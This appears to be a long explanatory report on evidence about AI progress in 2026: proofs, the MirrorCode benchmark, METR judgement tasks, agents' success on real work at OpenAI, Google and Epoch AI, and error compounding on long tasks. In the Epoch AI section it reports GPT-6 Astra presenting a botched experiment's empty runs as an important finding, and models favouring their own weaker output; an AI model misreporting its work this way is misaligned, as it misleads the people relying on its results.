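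Checking probably still helped at every stage. It supplied the rewards in training, can expose a false step before an agent builds on it, and let mathematicians trust a proof too long for anyone to read. People sometimes chose the direction too, but not always. According to Mowshowitz, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the Riemann proof, guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. But Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that a Claude model found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input.

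AI has acquired a kind of judgement in mathematics, but a bad choice there can show up within hours, while a research programme may take years to produce results.

### MirrorCode: weeks of work with an exact check

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR and launched in June 2026, also tests very long work, in this case in software. A model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests that the model never sees. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, bioinformatics tools and interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI's leaderboard covers the 15 medium and large programs, each to be written in two languages, usually Go and Ada, for a total of 30 tasks. Each model attempts every task three times.

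The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, though every model failed on the most complex programs. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The run in the headline cost $2,600, whereas older software benchmarks often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes another task that Opus 4.7 completed in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that this task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

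These results show that AI can make sustained progress on a large project when somebody has already decided what the finished product should do. Most software projects begin before that has been decided. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR employee conceded that MirrorCode was less representative of METR's existing tasks than hoped.

Even among tasks that a computer can score, agents' performance depends on how precisely the task is specified. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that agents already seemed to have a time horizon of more than 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. METR's tasks are less precisely specified, and the best measured horizon on them was then about 12 hours. Agents' apparent ability to complete long tasks in MirrorCode may therefore come partly from having an exact target.

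### METR's two judgement tasks

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) limited its main conclusion to checkable work, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks".

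The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included a few tasks that need judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. News reports describe two of them. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did so less well than human raters.

According to Newsroom America, METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The same article reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a rating above the bar, unless the bar was lower than the standard METR requires for evaluations it uses. METR's own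 labels are the safer guide, and they show a clear improvement, to somewhere near the passing standard. They don't include a success rate, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

The argument-scoring task is probably LMCA, a dataset by Cooper and colleagues that METR (2026) had used in September as one of five tasks for testing Opus 5.5. LMCA is about conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. These questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by debating. Cooper and colleagues think people can judge an argument about such a question more reliably than they can judge the conclusion. Opponents in a philosophical debate often agree on which objections are serious, even if they never agree on who is right.

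The dataset has 951 objections to 442 positions, on subjects from ethics to voting systems. Experts scored each objection from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, among them how central its target is, how successful the attack is, and how much of the text is beside the point ("dead weight"). A model gives its own scores, and the loss measures how far they are from the human ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which also used the dataset, gives the weights:

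loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

Each Δ is the gap between the model's score and the human's. If the human found an objection too unclear to follow, only the overall and clarity scores count. On the Aunt Dahlia objection, Opus 4 gave 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, and the main human rater gave 0 for both. Those two errors add 0.28 to the loss.

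LMCA largely measures agreement with one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections, and the other five raters contributed 512 ratings between them. A model with better judgement than Cooper would lose points wherever the two disagreed, so the dataset can't be used to detect superhuman judgement. A model could also predict scores partly from writing style, because the team's own long objections are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

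### A late start or missing feedback

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. If the LMCA trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Another benchmark tests research taste by having models design experiments, for example to find the best way to adapt a model to a task. A model with better taste reaches the same result with less computing power. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

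Todd thinks checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods should still work on judgement tasks, only more slowly. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. But he expects four more years of current trends to produce superhuman ability at many tasks that are hard to check.

Todd's examples rule out the idea that AI improves only where a machine can mark the answer right or wrong. They are weaker evidence about work with no usable score, because progress on such work can't be graphed. The research-taste benchmark's score is an amount of computing, which a machine can measure. Todd also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI text to passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. That is a real achievement, but preference training also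 rewards immediate appeal to readers, and the result is little evidence of whether a model could sustain a good novel.

The opposing view is that judgement depends on feedback that training can't supply. People who choose research directions well have usually seen several of their own choices succeed or fail over the years. A model can learn from what these people wrote or from their ratings, but this limits it to what they already knew. To go further, it would need to learn from real outcomes, and, as Patel points out, most events can't be rerun for practice. Kapoor expects a gap of this kind to persist, and told *MIT Technology Review* that the models' shortfall on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

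The study by Cooper and colleagues provides evidence for both views. Models with greater general ability were also better at rating arguments, although probably no one had trained them specifically for this, which suggests that some skill carries over. But letting a model reason at length before answering, which helps greatly in mathematics, typically did not improve its ratings, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had taught models to reason well only about checkable problems. However, the tests used models from 2025, and showing a model worked examples did make it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of its errors.

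METR's result on evaluation design favours Todd's view for the near term, because in a year models went from clear failure to a borderline pass on a task chosen because it is hard to check. The result can't show whether progress will continue once models are as good as the people who grade them. Improvement should slow near the graders' level if models learn judgement mainly from human text and ratings, but there is no obvious reason for it to stop there if skill carries over from checkable work.

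### Data that would separate the two explanations

A direct test would be to give one of two copies of a pretrained model extra reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone, such as coding. Graders who didn't know which copy had done the work would then compare the two on tasks that need judgement, such as producing designs and research plans. If the extra training improved this work as well as the code, skill would be carrying over. If it improved only the code, the recent gains in judgement must have come from better pretraining or from training on grades given by people and models. AI companies could run this experiment now, but outsiders can't run it on the leading models.

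METR could learn a good deal by giving every new generation of models the same judgement tasks and mixing in designs by human researchers for comparison. If the designs were scored numerically, results from four or five generations would show whether the gap between models and humans is closing, and how fast. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

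Grading work after its results are known would show whether it was good or only looked good. METR could record how promising its staff found each evaluation design, run the most promising ones, and check a year later which had distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. If AI and human designs received equal ratings but the AI ones turned out worse, that would mean models had learned to satisfy graders faster than they learned to design evaluations. But by the time the test finished, developers would have released several newer generations of models.

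## Whether benchmark gains appear in real work

People write benchmark tasks to test AI, so they usually supply everything a solver needs and a way to score the result. Real tasks come from people who want the result and who often leave out information, change their minds or ask for something impossible. Records from 2025 and 2026 show that agents do much worse on real work than their benchmark results would suggest, but the evidence on how fast they are improving is mixed.

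### Developers working with and without AI

METR ran the best-known early test between February and June 2025. It allowed experienced open-source developers to use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They took 19% longer on those tasks than on the ones where AI wasn't allowed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR struggled to repeat the trial.

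The follow-up began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They are probably the people AI helps most, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. If AI saved half of all developers 40% of their time and the others nothing, the average saving would be 20%, but a trial that only the second group joined would measure no saving.

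METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long they spent on each task. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025, and no equally reliable trial has measured the effect of later ones.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses company records, which don't depend on volunteers. It covers 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which programmers check one another's changes. Reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and asked for revisions to a larger share of the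 changes. Benchmark scoring usually ends when the tests pass, so it doesn't measure this extra review work.

### OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how agents perform on real tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 6 September, and a second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. Both cover tasks that members of OpenAI's research organisation gave to coding agents as part of their jobs.

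For the September report, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes the success rates more reliable for the remaining tasks, but it probably excludes more tasks that require judgement than tasks with checkable results. If agents are worse at tasks that require judgement, the published rates are too high for research work as a whole.

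The November report compares March with October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

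These figures don't count a task as a success if a researcher stepped in, even if the agent did most of the work. In the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had finished in the previous six months, alone or with help, involved at least one intervention.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with the October figures, but agents left alone with a typical day's work would have produced unsatisfactory results about two times in three.

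Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A computer can test much of that code, so ease of checking can't fully explain the difference. The code may also have to fit a large existing system, which makes a correct change harder to write than a correct stand-alone program.

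OpenAI's researchers value agents despite the failures. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would, hypothetically, have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. The September report adds that attendance had fallen at the office hours where several teams helped researchers with failing experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them.

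An agent with a low success rate can still save a lot of time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves 83 minutes on average, or 73 after subtracting those ten. If checking takes an hour longer because the mistakes are hard to spot, the net saving falls to about 13 minutes.

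Google published comparable figures in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used them to estimate the length of task on which Google's agents succeed 80% of the time. His published ratios imply about nine minutes for Google, and the same calculation gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI. Google's separate safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development but that people remained involved.

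### Epoch AI's own work and paid freelance projects

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested how much of Epoch AI's own work AI could do. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

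A model would have to score 100% on a task before Epoch AI could safely hand it over. The 35% that models missed may be the hardest part. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

One month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

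When the models' research was flawed, it was often because they didn't question their own results. They relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still crammed too much information into a chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

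In November, models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other faults harder to fix, because an agent that judges its first attempt to be the best available has no reason to try again.

No model passed any task, but Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered, so its test can show no passes even while AI takes over a growing share of the job. For example, it had already dropped basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

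The Remote Labor Index, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

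According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the original test had 240 projects in 23 fields. On a set of that size, the best result rose from six projects to about 99. Of the early failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

The number of freelance projects that agents pass rose from six to 99 in about a year, which is the clearest evidence that progress extends beyond tests a computer can score. But freelance projects are unusually easy to hand over, because a client hiring a stranger has to explain what an employee would already know. Much of Epoch AI's work depends on knowing what its readers need and what its staff consider a good chart, which may be why agents pass many freelance projects but none of Epoch AI's remaining tasks.

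### Naam's comparison with METR's graph

Naam argues that the companies' records undermine forecasts based on METR's graph. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark results would predict. He estimates the benchmark figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Benchmark-based estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
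|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Best models as of 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The published success rates allow a rough check of the figure of 133. METR's S-shaped curve needs only two points, and OpenAI's October results supply them:

1. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart.
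2. Success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so the log-odds fall by 0.46 per doubling.
3. The curve therefore reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours.
4. A success rate of 80% needs log-odds of 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.46, or about three, doublings shorter. That is about 16 minutes.
5. Dividing 26.7 hours by 16 minutes gives a ratio of about 100.

Naam's figure is therefore about right if his benchmark estimate is correct. But small errors in the success rates would change the result a lot, because 16 minutes is far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. If the two success rates had been 48% and 33%, the same calculation would give 34 minutes and a ratio of 48. Rates of 44% and 37% would give less than four minutes and a ratio of about 450.

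The gap is also smaller at 50% success, where the estimate of 2.2 hours lies within the range OpenAI measured. METR's 50% horizons have typically been four to six times its 80% horizons. On that basis, the benchmark estimate for the best models would be 107 to 160 hours, or about 50 to 70 times OpenAI's figure. For the matching model, it would be only about 12 to 18 times that figure. Naam's claim that real-work horizons are dozens of times shorter holds fairly well at 80% success, but whether it holds at 50% depends on which model he uses for the comparison.

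### Why the two sets of figures may differ

METR and OpenAI may be measuring different people's time. METR bases its task lengths on newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, one would expect a gap of that size even if agents did equally well on both kinds of task. This difference could explain most or all of the 12-to-18-fold gap at 50% success. The explanation is unconfirmed because OpenAI's September report describes the estimate only as the time "a human" would take.

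The success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate, and users tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If tasks of a given length also became harder, OpenAI's figures would understate how much its agents improved.

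People can also learn from experience not to give agents tasks that the agents will fail at. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of the easier three-hour tasks and 5% of the harder ones. If the easier ones make up a third of what researchers delegate, its success rate is 23%. If that share rises to three quarters, the rate doubles to 46% without any improvement in the agent. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise at OpenAI, since agents also improved on tests with fixed tasks, but based on the published figures, the effect could still be large.

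Naam discusses another objection in an addendum, which is that some real requests are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in somebody else's system, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach a success rate of 80%. Removing that share of requests, all of them failures, from OpenAI's October figures would raise the two success rates to 54% and 41%. The 80% horizon would double to about 34 minutes, and the ratio would fall from about 100 to 48.

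Nobody has published the true share of requests that are impossible. Human researchers would also fail at some of the possible ones. METR's human testers, for example, failed in about half of their attempts at all but the shortest tasks. A fair comparison would need people's success rate on the same requests that OpenAI's researchers give to agents.

Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, and critics suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work gives this some support. That lead also weakens the case for Naam's method of estimating benchmark horizons, because it shows that two models with nearly the same index score can differ greatly on real tasks.

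Anthropic's own figures don't show conclusively whether benchmark gains appear in real work. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude provided some of the ratings itself. The estimate measures how much of the work Claude does, so it can't be converted into a success rate on tasks of a given length. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI.

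### Level of performance and rate of growth

Naam makes a second claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict. Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's March figures gives a longer comparison:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
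| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real work tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 50% of the time grew about as fast as the same measure has grown on METR's tasks since 2023, but the length they could complete 80% of the time hardly grew. Both estimates come from fitting curves to the same four success rates. The agents improved most on the longest tasks, where they had failed most often. This made the fitted curve flatter, which implies little change on short tasks.

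The 50% result is more reliable because it requires much less extrapolation. But many employers care more about the 80% figure, since an agent that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does. So Naam may be right that growth is slow at the success rate he chose, and the optimists are right that agents can attempt much longer work than they could in March.

The other evidence on growth is similarly uneven. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose very quickly, though half of the latest score depends on one model's lead over its rivals. On Epoch AI's tasks, the leading Claude model went from 65% in the October report to 82% in the November report, while OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%. That comparison may be unsound if Epoch AI changed the tasks or the marking between reports.

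The evidence about the level of performance is better. OpenAI's unassisted success rates, Epoch AI's marking and the delays that Chen and Stratton found in code review all indicate that companies can't hand over jobs of many hours to an AI system just because its benchmark horizon is that long. The corrections for familiarity with the code and for impossible requests could shrink the measured gap a great deal, but they wouldn't make a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks more useful to people who need the work done.

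The delay this gap causes in real work depends mostly on how fast the horizon grows. At 50% success, a gap of 50 to 70 times is about six doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every five months, agents inside OpenAI would need about two and a half years to reach the task lengths that benchmarks imply for the best models of September 2026. At 80% success, closing a 100-fold gap at the slower rate would take about ten years.

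## Whether AI systems are still brittle and unreliable on long tasks

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but only 35% of tasks twice as long. Sceptics have two explanations for results like these. One is brittleness, meaning that a system fails after a change that would not trouble a person who understood the task. The other is that even a tiny chance of error at each step makes most long tasks fail unless the system notices and fixes its mistakes. The best-known experiments on both explanations used problems far simpler than any that OpenAI's researchers delegate to agents.

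### Altered school problems and larger puzzles

In 2024, researchers at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a test of whether language models had learned to solve school mathematics problems or only to recognise familiar ones. They turned questions from a popular benchmark into templates in which the names and numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. Scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed.

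Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65% across the models tested, far more than changing the numbers did. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. The small drops from changed numbers are weak evidence of brittleness, since scores vary by chance and some sums are harder than others. The irrelevant remark is a better test, although pupils also tend to assume that they should use every number in a question.

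Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), gave reasoning models puzzles whose size the researchers could adjust. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The models coped with small and medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when they were given the solution method.

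Published replies found faults in the test. The longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits. In the river-crossing puzzles, a small boat must carry pairs of people across under rules about who may be left with whom. Some of these puzzles had no solution, but the scoring counted every answer to them as a failure. The output limit explains the failures on the tallest towers better than those at around ten disks, because Apple allowed 64,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 60 for each of the 1,023 moves a ten-disk tower requires.

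Sinha, Arun and colleagues offered another explanation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). The models followed the correct method for many moves before going wrong, so they evidently knew the plan but failed to carry it out. To test execution alone, the researchers gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number. At each turn, the model looked up a given word's number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this experiment, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

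Reasoning greatly increased the number of steps models could complete in one answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four without it, while R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The task size at which models fail therefore reflects their current ability, not a fixed limit of the method. Agents have since completed much longer tasks by using tools. On MirrorCode, one rebuilt a program, which would take a person weeks.

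Small changes to a task can still make weaker models less reliable. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two small open reasoning models chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain were identical to a separate 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 87% of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 72% of 800 attempts when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, tested at 48 and 96 steps, the gap was about 32 percentage points.

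The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the question, which added only 144 tokens for the first model. This is brittleness in the strict sense, because a person working through the first 24 sums would hardly be affected by the rest of the list. But both models are far weaker than the leading ones, and chains of sums are very different from an agent's usual work.

### How small errors add up

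Yann LeCun has argued that errors must compound in any system that produces its output one piece at a time. His argument holds only if the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task.

1. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e.
2. The chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e)^n.
3. Setting this equal to one half gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e).
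4. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so n is about 0.69/e.

However small the error rate per step is, the chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer. A system with a 1% error rate per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula gives reason for optimism:

| Error per step | Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
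|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 7 |
| 1% | 99% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 6,931 |

Across the last three rows, accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point, which would look like a plateau on a benchmark of single steps, but the length of task the system can complete grows a hundredfold. If GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet succeed half the time at the lengths given for them, the formula implies error rates of about 0.03% and 0.16% per step. Few tests would detect that difference, but it let GPT-5 complete tasks almost five times as long.

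*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to explain why time horizons might grow exponentially. A model's error rate tends to fall as a power law in training compute. If compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially, and the horizon, which is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, can rise exponentially without any sudden change in the model's abilities.

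However, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation, based on a standard estimate of how that computation affects a model's ability to predict text. At fourfold growth a year, a 90-fold increase takes more than three years, whereas METR's measured horizon has doubled every seven months or faster. Larger training runs therefore can't account for most of the trend. The rest must come from sources such as more efficient training methods, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better recovery from mistakes. The estimate is rough because errors in predicting text are an imperfect proxy for an agent's mistakes.

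### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's tasks, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, just as a radioactive substance decays. Its 50% horizon, h, is its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

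p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also gives the length an agent can manage at any other success rate, which is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the results are:

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length |
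|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute 23 seconds |

The first row can be checked against METR's measurements. Ord used METR's 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures METR reported in March 2026 for the same model on the same set of tasks, and *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post by tdo (2025), relays METR's figures for GPT-5.

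| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 figures | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 figures | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well and GPT-5 badly. Across the models in METR's original study, 80% horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three. Agents fail on short tasks more often than the formula predicts.

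Ord revised the model in February 2026. In Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale, and k determines whether the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were all below 1, at around 0.6 for the AI models and about 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore complete more of the very long tasks and fewer of the very short ones. The AI models' k had changed little over the years, so their progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

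METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's, but according to Ord, Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon (the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time) one-twentieth as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

Zhao then showed that curves of this kind can't establish that failure rates fall within a task. The same pattern appears if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. Agents that haven't failed after 20 steps are mostly on the easier tasks, so the average risk has fallen to about 2.2%, even though the risk on each task has stayed the same.

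Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data, no model's failure rate clearly fell over the course of a task. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the older data, and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. But this reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. That assumption failed for the chains of sums, where the same steps were harder in longer chains. Because METR's records show only whether an agent finished, they can't establish whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

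### Errors that lead to more errors

LeCun's formula treats each step as independent of the last. Sinha and colleagues tested this by rewriting the record of a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measuring the model's accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to continue whatever text they are given, so they tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors. Accuracy also fell below its starting level when the record had no mistakes, so length by itself lowers accuracy somewhat.

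Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model reason before each answer largely removed the effect. That is encouraging for present systems, nearly all of which reason, but the result may not hold in messier work, where an early mistake changes the files an agent is working on as well as the text it reads.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the harm from such carry-over. Suppose an agent makes each of four repairs correctly 80% of the time when it does them separately. If doing them in sequence adds no difficulty, it should complete all four in 0.8^4, or 41%, of attempts. If it completes all four in only 10% of attempts, doing them in sequence has made success about four times rarer. The cause could be clutter in the agent's working memory, damage from its own earlier changes or a forgotten goal, but the comparison doesn't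 show which.

Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark called ChainSWE that comes close to this comparison. It has 304 software bugs arranged in 100 sequences. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of the 663 failures on later bugs in a sequence, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from a correct starting point. So nearly half of these failures came from what the agents had done earlier or how they dealt with it, rather than from the difficulty of the bug.

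Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, shows an even larger drop. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted software milestones separately, but the best score was 38% when they had to work through all of them in one project. Some of that drop occurs because a later milestone can depend on several earlier ones, so early failures compound. ChainSWE is therefore better evidence that long tasks are harder than the difficulty of their separate steps would predict.

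When Qwen3-8B was given the correct result of step 24 in Zhao's chains of sums and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. Users of AI agents can likewise break a project into parts, provided someone can confirm that each part is right before the next begins.

### Whether agents repair their mistakes

LeCun's second assumption, that one error ruins the task, matters even more. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, only e(1 − r) of its steps cause lasting damage, and the 50% length becomes:

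n ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − r))

An agent with a 1% error rate that repairs nine in ten of its errors can go about 690 steps, as far as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Better error recovery would therefore raise time horizons even if models made mistakes just as often.

Some evidence suggests that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model, and found that the later model adapted to mistakes much better and was less likely to repeat actions that had already failed. However, they read only about 30 runs for each model, and both models are now old.

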